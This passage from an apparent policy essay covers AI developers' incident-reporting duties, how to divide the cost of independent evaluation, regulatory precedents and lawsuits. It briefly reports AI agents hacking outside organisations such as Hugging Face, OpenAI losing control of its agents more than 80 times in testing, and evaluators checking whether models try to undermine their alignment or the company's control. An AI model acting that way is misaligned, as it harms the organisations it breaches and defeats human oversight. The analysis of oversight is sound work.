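The laws require every frontier developer to report certain serious incidents to an authority. They also require public agencies to receive these reports and, in the three states, to publish a summary. Before these laws, nobody could say which official a developer should tell or by when.

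The four laws assign only part of the wider duty. None requires a developer to publish an account of deleted backups, warn the customer's software supplier or tell a rival that its agents may have the same fault. No one is required to report most near misses or to keep a common international record. Elsewhere there may be no rules at all. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

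A developer could reply that legislators considered what companies should report and left these things out on purpose. This reply has some merit, because legislators have to weigh the value of more reports against the work of writing and reading them, and a company might reasonably accept their judgment about what to require.

But little in the text of SB 53 suggests that a developer's responsibility ends at the line. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the frontier, so the legislature saw value in reports it did not demand. It also found that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Another clause adds the new duties to any that other laws impose, but it concerns legal duties and doesn't show that a moral one exists.

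SB 53's threshold is also weak evidence of what developers owe anyone, because it emerged from bargaining. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after Wiener softened it to overcome industry opposition. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed the earlier bill, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. It would therefore be strange for the company to hold that the present law already covers everything worth reporting.

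Theories of duty differ on what developers owe beyond what these laws require. If each developer has an imperfect duty to share the lessons of its failures, the laws set a minimum for the worst cases and leave the company some choice about the rest. O'Neill could agree that this duty still exists but deny that Lena can claim any particular report until an institution assigns it. Someone who thinks unassigned duties guide nobody would say that, outside the statutes, there is so far only a good reason to pass better laws.

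The third position is hard to accept for the Medicare breach, where OpenAI was an obvious party to warn the Australian government. It is more plausible for a common record or an independent investigation, because someone has to decide who will do the work and who will pay for it. Naming the company whose agent caused an incident in a law doesn't settle whether that company should bear the whole cost.

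## How to divide the cost of independent evaluation

When an agent causes an incident, its developer is an obvious party to bill, but a common fund for evaluation has no obvious payer. Suppose six frontier developers accept that they must jointly pay for a fund that will cost 60 units a year. They still need to know how much each of them owes. There may already be a correct answer for them to work out, or it may be that no company owes a particular amount until someone sets a rule.

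### From the whole cost to a share

Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares shared duties with a birthday cake. Ten guests, including Fernando, together have a claim to the whole cake. We can infer that Fernando may have a tenth only if we assume that the guests should divide it equally. They could instead give bigger slices to hungrier guests, hold a lottery, or just make sure that everyone gets some. Schulz calls a rule for dividing the cake a distributive scheme, and argues that without such a scheme we can't work out what each member of a group should do from the group's duty alone.

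Schulz thinks there is rarely only one way to divide the work, because members can nearly always swap tasks. If three students have to organise a protest, any of them could get the permits, run the social media campaign or paint the banner. Money is even easier to rearrange, since any six amounts that add up to 60 would pay for the evaluations.

An organisation may also have decided in advance who does what. Members of a lifeboat crew already know who will steer when they launch, while bystanders who take the same boat have to work it out. The six developers, like the bystanders, have no prior arrangement. They do have more time than rescuers, because they are dividing an annual bill and nobody will die if they spend a month arguing about percentages.

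Some divisions are still better than others. Schulz requires a scheme to have a moral justification, and there is none for making the smallest developer pay all 60 units. It is uncertain whether good reasons rule out all divisions but one.

### Four rules for the same bill

In this example, six developers, A to F, have revenues in the ratio 30:20:20:15:10:5. The table shows how four rules would divide the 60 units among them. The figures for revenue, computing power and risk are all invented.

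| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power | By risk created | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| F | 10 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| **Total** | **60** | **60** | **60** | **60** | **33** |

Equal shares require only the number of developers. They make sense if each company benefits about equally from the fund and has an equal say in running it. But F has a sixth of A's revenue, so the same payment of 10 takes six times as large a share of F's revenue. The result also depends on how one counts companies. If A and B merged, five developers would owe 12 each. The merged company would save 8, and the other four would each pay 2 more.

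Dividing by revenue avoids this, because the merged company would owe 30, just as A and B did separately. The usual reason for this rule is that richer companies can pay more easily. They may also gain more from evaluation, since they have more sales to lose if the public stops trusting AI. But it is hard to decide which revenue to count. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a charge based on total revenue would mostly reflect a business that has little to do with frontier models. Counting only AI revenue would give companies a reason to report AI income as other income. It would also exempt a developer that gives its models away, even if those models need just as much testing.

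Charging developers by computing power ties the fee to the work of evaluation, because models trained with more computing power generally take more work to evaluate. Developers also already keep some of the necessary records because state laws set thresholds for computing power. But computing power is as rough a guide to danger here as it is in those laws, and a company might pay more for running large safety experiments unless the rule excluded them.

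The argument for charging by risk is that whoever creates a danger should pay to control it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that companies engaged in risky activities know more than others about the risks, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. A charge that fell as a company became safer would give it a reason to spend more. In this example, F is small but careless, so it pays the most under this rule.

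Nobody could fill in the risk column for real companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, and several companies measured their risk relative to their competitors. A fund could not calculate bills from such policies. It would need evaluations to find out how risky each developer was, and developers would have a new reason to dispute bad findings if those findings raised their bills.

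Kalkar and colleagues suggest basing each company's fee on how much work evaluators expect to do, given its model families, the material changes it makes to them, the access evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. Smaller companies would pay less, on a sliding scale. A developer with many powerful models would usually pay more, as it would if fees were based on risk, but an evaluator could estimate the work before finding out how dangerous the models were.

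There are sensible reasons for all four rules in the table, and it is hard to see how thinking longer about the developers' shared duty would show that A owes 18 units rather than 10. But under every rule, A owes at least 6 and F at least 3. The developers' lowest figures add up to 33 units, so people who accept any of these rules already agree on how to divide more than half of the cost. If Schroeder is right that a member owes at least what every reasonable plan would require, each developer already owes its lowest figure, and only the remaining 27 units have to wait for a decision.

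This result depends on which rules are reasonable. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the public should fund the infrastructure for evaluating frontier AI because it is a public good, like a national system of measurement standards. If taxpayers should pay for everything, the lowest figure for every developer is zero. Kalkar and colleagues reject full public funding because the companies introduce the risks and profit from the products. Government and industry can also share the cost, as the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry do in funding the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees review the institute's research so that neither funder controls the results.

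### When one developer pays nothing

Suppose the six settle on equal shares of 10, and then F refuses to pay.

| What the other five owe | What each pays | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own shares | 10 | 50 |
| Their own shares and an equal part of the gap | 12 | 60 |
| The whole cost, if asked | Up to 60 at first | 60 |

Cohen's and Murphy's views about defaulters imply that the others may normally stop at 10. If they do, the evaluators have to drop a sixth of their work. If the others must close the gap, each pays 12 and has a complaint against F for the extra 2. These extra payments add up to the 10 that F withheld, so if F pays late, each of the others should get 2 back.

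Lawyers call the third arrangement joint and several liability. The fund can ask any one developer for all 60 units. Suppose it asks A, the richest. A pays the 60, then collects 10 each from B, C, D and E, which leaves it paying 20: its own share and F's. Unless a further rule makes the others split F's share with A, whichever company the fund asks bears all of that share. This arrangement is convenient for the evaluators, who need only one solvent payer, but few companies would volunteer for it.

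The choice of shares also affects how much the fund loses if a company refuses to pay. Under equal shares, it loses 10 whoever refuses. Under shares by revenue, it loses 3 if F refuses but 18 if A does. If the other companies had to cover A's share in proportion to their revenues, B's bill would rise from 12 to just over 17. So dividing by revenue charges small companies less but makes the fund depend heavily on its largest member, which could threaten to leave if evaluators became too strict. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce this danger by making companies pay in advance, keeping a reserve and giving the fund a legal power to collect unpaid fees.

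### Who pays the evaluators now

No such fund exists yet, and the developers have made separate arrangements. Besides giving METR access, Anthropic works with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors.

Some of these arrangements are much larger than earlier ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes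 a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Who pays these evaluators is less clear than who gives them access. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. METR relies on donations, so donors pay most of the evaluators' costs when it examines Anthropic, even though Anthropic is one of the world's richest start-ups. OpenAI's agreements don't by themselves show who pays Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. If OpenAI does, all three depend on it for both access and part of their income.

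*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and traced the 519 evaluations cited in them to the organisations that carried them out and their funders. Developers did 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. Outside organisations did the rest, about 166, and the same few appeared repeatedly. Some of them received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate, and a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied much of the funding. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some funding ties.

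If developers have a duty to bear the cost of evaluation, a company that hosts METR has so far met only part of it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer has to supervise evaluators, protect its secrets and make staff available, and that an investigation can take longer than planned. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach but spent six. The host bears these costs anyway, so the six developers only need a rule for dividing the cost of the evaluators' salaries and of work that helps everyone, such as developing better tests.

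Donations let METR avoid depending on developers for income, but donors can change their minds, and a few foundations could not easily pay for continuous evaluation of every frontier company. Charging the developers could raise more money but would risk the evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to banks paying credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to give high ratings.

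The AI Evaluator Forum letter is meant to guard against this. Its signatories want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and want funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report. A contract with a single company can meet the first condition fairly easily, but the second is harder to meet because the company can always decline to renew. If developers paid into a common fund, A could not cut off an evaluator that had criticised it, as long as the others kept paying and A had no say over the evaluator's next assignment.

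A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority orders an independent review of a financial firm, the firm pays even if the regulator picks the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI, in which a fund administrator would assign the evaluators. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

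Developers can also influence an evaluation through redactions and personal ties, which a common fund would not prevent. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust even though METR took no money from the company. Critics have also pointed to personal ties, such as an Anthropic employee who recently left to join METR.

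### Whether the findings change anything

Developers might also ask what their 60 units would buy. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for evidence in 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings and classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

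Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have publicly documented the response and linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). Governments did not do much better, with some uptake in policy documented for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

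These figures probably understate how much evaluation achieves. If an evaluator warned a company about a weakness and the company quietly fixed it, the study would count that as no response. A company may have good security reasons for not describing a fix, or may not want to credit an outsider. Most of the reports also came out before developers began embedding evaluators, who can check privately whether a fix works. Even so, the public would struggle to tell a developer that ignored every finding from one that fixed everything without saying so.

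This affects how much evaluation costs as well as how useful it is. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs and transport, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and following up on them could make companies respond more consistently. Follow-up costs money, so the budget that Kalkar and colleagues propose includes a reserve for retesting models, repeating evaluations and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. If the six developers budget only for first tests, 60 units may be too little, and in that case each developer's share will be too low, even if they divide the total fairly.

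### What drug makers pay their regulator

Other industries have had to divide similar costs. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and half that for an application without clinical data. It also paid an annual fee of about $442,000 for each approved prescription product, up to five per application. The agency recalculates the fees every year.

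These figures come from a revenue target that the agency calculates by a formula in the law, and no one could have derived them from what drug makers owe patients. Application fees have to raise a fifth of the target and annual product fees the rest, and the agency divides each part by the number of fees it expects to collect. A company's share therefore depends on how many products it submits and sells, which roughly measures both its size and the work it creates for the agency. Small companies can usually have their first application fee waived.

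Under the same split, the six AI developers would pay 12 units for new models and 48 for models already in use. If they released eight new models in a year and had 24 in use, the fee would be 1.5 units for each new model and 2 for each one in use. F, with one of each, would pay 3.5 units. But developers often update their models, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. A company could avoid the fee for a new model by calling it an update, so the fund would need a rule about which changes make a model new.

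The fees are easy to collect because the agency won't review an application until the company has paid, and the company can't sell the drug without approval. Drug makers also benefited, because reviews had been slow and the agency used the money to hire more reviewers and committed to deadlines. Frontier developers generally don't need anyone's approval to release a model in the United States, so a fee would not get their products to market any sooner.

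The industry keeps some influence even when the money is pooled. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies. But a single drug maker can't withhold next year's fee to punish the agency for rejecting its drug, whereas an AI developer can punish its evaluator by refusing to rehire it.

### What reactor operators owe after another operator's accident

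The Price-Anderson Act makes US nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any one of their reactors. The operator of a large power reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors in the country split the excess equally per reactor. They owe at most about $158 million per reactor for one accident, plus a small surcharge for legal costs, and pay no more than about $25 million of it per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, this could raise up to roughly $15 billion.

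Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage and the insurance pays the first $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion comes to about $47 million for each of 95 reactors, which the operators could pay over two years. A company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million even if its own safety record was perfect.

This arrangement is one possible answer to whether the company that caused an incident should bear the whole cost. The operator involved covers the first part through its own insurance, and then all operators contribute. This avoids the worst feature of joint and several liability, which is that one operator can be left with the whole bill. If the damage exceeds what the operators owe, Congress has to decide how to deal with the rest.

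The operators accepted this in exchange for a limit on their liability, without which few private companies would have built reactors. They must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in advance that they could pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit, and they need its licence to operate. No accident has yet triggered the shared payments, but the possibility of having to pay gives each operator a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. This may be one reason the industry set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

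### What AI has and what it lacks

| What the schemes needed | Drug fees | Reactor payments | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Something to count** | Applications and products | Reactors | Models above a computing threshold, though updates blur the count |
| **A law that sets the shares** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **A body that can make companies pay** | The drug regulator | The nuclear regulator | None for a common fund |
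| **Something to withhold** | Review of the drug | The licence to operate | Nothing comparable in the US |
| **A benefit for the payers** | Faster reviews | A limit on liability | Not yet |

AI is much closer to having a unit for dividing the cost than a body that can collect the money, since lawmakers have already chosen thresholds that identify the largest models. The audits that Illinois law and the White House accord call for don't need a common fund, because each developer hires its own auditor. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. If it passed, developers would have a stronger reason to want quick and reliable evaluation, and might accept a fee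 to pay for it.

A nuclear-style rule would be harder to apply to AI. It relies on insurance to pay first, which may not be available because some insurers exclude harms from AI. It is also harder to tell which of several companies' agents, products and safeguards caused a loss than to tell which reactor had an accident.

The developers could start without a law. Clothing brands that signed the International Accord, an agreement on safety in garment factories, pay for its work through fees on a sliding scale. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Oversight Board for six years. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Six developers could combine these ideas by each putting several years' payments into a trust that none of them controlled. A company that later disliked the evaluators' findings could refuse to add more money, but could not take back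 what it had already paid. The developers could also start before agreeing on a perfect rule for dividing the cost. In the example, they could pay the 33 units that every rule requires and negotiate over the other 27 while the evaluators began work.

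## Whether a duty without a claimant can be enforced

If one of the six developers refused to pay into the trust, the other five could complain, and so could anyone who wanted its models tested. But whether anyone could make it pay depends on whether compulsion is justified for this kind of duty, who has standing to compel payment, and whether the breach is definite enough to prove.

A duty can be enforced without a claimant. When a driver runs a red light on an empty street, it is hard to name anyone the driver wronged, but few people doubt that the state may fine the driver. The police have the job of doing so, and a camera can prove what happened. With the safety duties that developers may share, it is harder to establish who may penalize a breach, whose job that is, and whether a breach occurred.

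### Duties that nobody may compel

Writers in the tradition that began with Hugo Grotius would object to compulsion itself. Grotius called a right perfect if its holder may use force to secure it. Someone with an imperfect right, as Schroeder explains, is owed something but may not use force to get it. For example, an old friend who helped you through a bad year may deserve your help with the rent, but can't take the money from your wallet or ask a court to make you pay.

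Samuel Pufendorf, writing later in the seventeenth century, applied the distinction to duties, arguing that society can't exist unless people keep some duties, while others only make it better to live in. He thought severe measures were reasonable for the first kind and excessive for the second. It isn't obvious which kind developers' shared safety duties are. A society can do without a common format for incident reports, but it may find it harder to do without checks on agents that can break into hospital computers.

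Immanuel Kant only partly belongs to this tradition. He thought that other people can force someone to act but can never force them to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, because people can only adopt ends for themselves. The law therefore cannot enforce a duty to have such an end. But Kant also believed in perfect duties to oneself, which nobody else may enforce, so he did not equate perfect duties with enforceable ones. And he allowed governments to tax the wealthy to support people who could not meet their basic needs, even though the tax doesn't make anyone charitable.

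In the same way, no law can make Meta's board care about safety, though a law could make Meta pay an evaluator. Willingness matters more for some duties than for others. A thank-you letter written under threat is worthless, but a test can find the same faults even if the company paid for it reluctantly. Incident reports fall in between, because the state can force a company to file one, but employees who resent the rule may write as little as it permits.

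### Mill on exacting a duty

John Stuart Mill argued in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, other people's disapproval or their own conscience. He held that others may exact any duty from a person, "as one exacts a debt", and he included imperfect duties in this. Imperfect duties differ from other duties because nobody has a right to their performance. People must practise charity, for example, but not towards any definite person or at any set time.

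Mill therefore separated two questions that Grotius had joined: whether anyone may exact a duty, and whether anyone has a right to its performance. This means compulsion can be justified without a claimant, but not in every case. Disapproval may be punishment enough, and Mill accepted that prudence or other people's interests can be reasons not to exact a duty. On his account, a developer that never shares the lessons of its failures deserves at least criticism. Anyone who wants to fine it must also show that a fine would do more good than harm.

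In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill lists things that society may compel people to do for the benefit of others, such as giving evidence in court and bearing a fair share of the common defence or of any other joint work that society needs. An incident record shared by AI developers is arguably joint work of this kind.

Allen Buchanan gave a further reason for compulsion in *The Right to a Decent Minimum of Health Care* (1984). People may sincerely want the poor to have health care that only a large joint scheme can provide. But each may reason that the scheme will succeed or fail whatever they give, and spend the money on a smaller good deed instead, so the scheme fails. Buchanan concluded that the state could be justified in making people contribute even if the poor had no right to the care. With only six developers, one company's payment makes a visible difference, so none can easily dismiss its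 share as pointless. But each may still fear paying while its rivals do not, and a law that made all six pay would remove that fear.

Mill's account fits taxes and criminal law more easily than Grotius's does. If a plumber owes $5,000 in income tax, no patient or schoolchild can demand the money, yet the state may take it by force. A follower of Grotius can answer that the state holds the right, since Grotius recognised a superior right of the community over its members' property for the sake of the common good. This answer preserves the definition, but it also means that a developer can't avoid being compelled merely by showing that no member of the public has a claim against it.

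### Officials who act for the public

Officials enforce criminal law. A burglary victim who forgives the burglar cannot end the prosecution, and a prosecutor can usually drop the case even if the victim objects. On the will theory, this power to continue or drop a prosecution makes the state the claimant. A court can convict someone without deciding whether that theory is correct.

Regulators can also act before anybody has suffered harm. A health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close it without waiting for a customer to fall ill. This suits independent evaluation particularly well, because it is hard to say afterwards whom a missing evaluation harmed, and an inspector needs to find only that the evaluation did not take place.

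The drawback is that everybody else depends on the official to act. A regulator may have too few staff, or may not want to offend a company the government is trying to win over. Courts rarely order prosecutors to bring a case, so a member of the public who wants one can do little except complain, campaign and vote.

### A school place in Tower Hamlets

Public bodies have duties to the public too, and English judges have had to decide what an individual can do about a breach. The Education Act 1944 required every local education authority to secure enough schools for its area. In the late 1980s, Tower Hamlets in east London was short of primary school places, and a father named Ali, whose child had no place, took the authority to court.

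In *R v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Ali* (1990), Lord Justice Woolf called the authority's obligation a "target duty". The authority had to aim to provide enough school places, but a shortage did not automatically put it in breach if it was doing what it reasonably could to fix the problem. The duty existed to benefit the public in general and gave no individual a personal right of action for a missing place. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in 2003 about a council's general duty to look after the welfare of children in need in its area.

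A target duty still has some force, because a court can intervene if an authority abandons the target or misunderstands what the law requires of it. But the number of children without desks isn't enough to prove a breach, because the court has to judge the authority's efforts.

A statute that required developers to "support independent evaluation" might work similarly. A regulator could ask whether a company had made reasonable efforts, but Lena could not insist that it test the particular agent she uses. The comparison favors developers, though. Judges are lenient with a local authority partly because it has to meet many other duties from a limited budget. A company with billions of dollars in revenue would find it harder to explain why it couldn't afford an evaluator.

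### Who may sue over a crocodile

A legislature that doesn't trust officials to act can let members of the public sue. The US Congress did this in the Endangered Species Act, which allows "any person" to sue over a violation. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, used it to challenge a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting on how their projects abroad would affect endangered species. Two of its members, who had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, said they hoped to return and might then find fewer crocodiles, elephants and leopards.

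In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the group had no standing. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own that results from the defendant's conduct and that a court order is likely to remedy. Two of the group's members hoped to travel "some day" but had no definite plans, which was not enough. Congress could not create standing by letting anyone sue, because harm to the interest everyone shares in having the government obey the law is not a concrete injury to each citizen.

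The injury can be small. The Court accepted that wanting to observe an animal is an interest it can protect. By the same reasoning, Beth, who plays in the park that Carl drove across, probably has a concrete injury, while somebody a thousand miles away who merely cares about parks does not.

Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a case in which a federal court in Hawaii applied this rule to AI. Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it had put safety measures in place. Hunt claimed to have a personal stake because of expertise in AI safety. The court disagreed and dismissed the suit for lack of standing, but allowed Hunt to amend four of the five claims.

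The public may find it easier to sue over incident data than over evaluation, if a law requires developers to publish the data. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted information about a lobbying group's finances that they believed the law required the group to disclose. The Supreme Court accepted that being unable to get this information was a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it indicated that plaintiffs must also show that the missing information had some consequence for them. Lena could explain that she needs an incident report to decide whether to let an agent manage her clients' files. She could not make this argument about a report that the law requires a developer to file confidentially.

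Congress can also let a private person sue in the government's place. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a contractor has defrauded the government can bring the case and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Supreme Court has held that such a person has standing because the government has transferred part of its claim to them. A similar law for AI could reward an engineer who proved that a developer had hidden a reportable incident.

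### What a developer can be fined

None of the main AI laws goes this far. They leave the penalties to officials.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who may seek or impose it** | Only the state's Attorney General, in court | The state's Attorney General, in court | The European Commission |
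| **What others can do** | Alert the Attorney General | Alert the Attorney General | Complain to the authorities, a right the Act gives expressly to companies that build on a model |

These laws show that a legislature can make a duty enforceable without giving any user a claim. Lena can report her suspicions to an official in all three places, but she can't collect a fine or require the official to seek one. California does let employees covered by SB 53 sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

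A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, while one missed report in California would cost it at most $1 million. Suppose California attached the same $1 million maximum to a duty to spend $10 million a year on evaluation. A company that ignored the duty for a year and paid the fine once would save $9 million. Bad publicity might cost it more than that, but then the company would have complied mainly to avoid the publicity, not the fine.

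A large fine has little effect if the authority can't show that the law applies. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that the EU's AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. In California, officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold, so they could not penalise a failure to report it.

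### When a broken promise is deceptive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act where these laws do not, because developers have made many public statements about safety. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

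The FTC has already used this power to enforce voluntary promises. Most American companies had no general federal duty to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC could charge those that published one and then broke it. Facebook settled such charges in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

Suppose a developer tells customers that outsiders test every model before release, and then releases one that nobody outside the company has tested. The statement is false, and a business choosing a coding agent might well have relied on it. Sam Altman's pledge to give assessors employee-level access is a harder case, because a company that falls short of a pledge about the future has not necessarily misled anybody. The FTC would have a better case if OpenAI had never intended to keep the pledge, or kept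 advertising the access after deciding not to grant it. The agency would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, most of whom have probably never heard of it. Signing the White House accord raises the same difficulties.

By the end of September 2026, the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent the two companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency also wanted documents about safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies had told the public with what their agents had done. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is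 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). None of these demands is a finding that either company broke the law.

Even if the FTC wins a deception case, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It obtains an order, as it did with Facebook, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act. The law of deception also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that has never mentioned outside testing is unlikely to mislead anyone by going without it.

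### Lawsuits in California and Florida

*Lujan* limits only the federal courts, and states can set their own rules on standing. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and plaintiffs can use it to enforce other statutes that give them no right to sue. Until 2004, anyone could bring such a case on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used this to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches, so voters restricted private suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the practice. Public prosecutors can still sue without showing any loss.

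Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, used this law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in a complaint dated 29 September 2026 and filed on its own behalf, not for a class of victims. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST argues OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly causing its agents to access another company's systems without permission. LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

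Hugging Face could have sued under the computer crime law, which lets the owner of a computer system sue for its losses. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" but said it was not taking action. LASST is suing because Hugging Face won't, so it needs a loss of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach.

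The argument has some support in a 2023 decision by California's Supreme Court, which accepted that a doctors' association could have standing because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, as long as the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit. But OpenAI could reply that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work. LASST is seeking court orders and its legal fees, but no damages. One order would forbid OpenAI to access other people's systems without authorisation, directly or through its agents. In early October the case had only just begun, and OpenAI had called it "completely without merit".

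Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much broader suit on 12 November, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The first-named plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, whose *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California law and lists Whitmer among the lawyers. It quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

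Such warnings may help show that the companies knew of the danger, but a danger to everyone is not in itself a loss of money or property for these four groups. The groups will need something closer to LASST's diverted hours. They also have to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, which is easier for some of the five practices they challenge than for others. Statutes already forbid hacking, for example, but it is much less clear which law forbids developing superintelligence. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

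California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which California law defines as one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way, but the attorney general can sue on behalf of the people of California, so he does not need a victim like Ann.

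Bonta could also subpoena OpenAI while he was still investigating, a power the nonprofits lacked before they sued. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may rest on different definitions, but the gap suggests how much a company can leave out when it chooses what to disclose. But subpoenas have limits. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering them mostly with public information and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe every incident it knew about.

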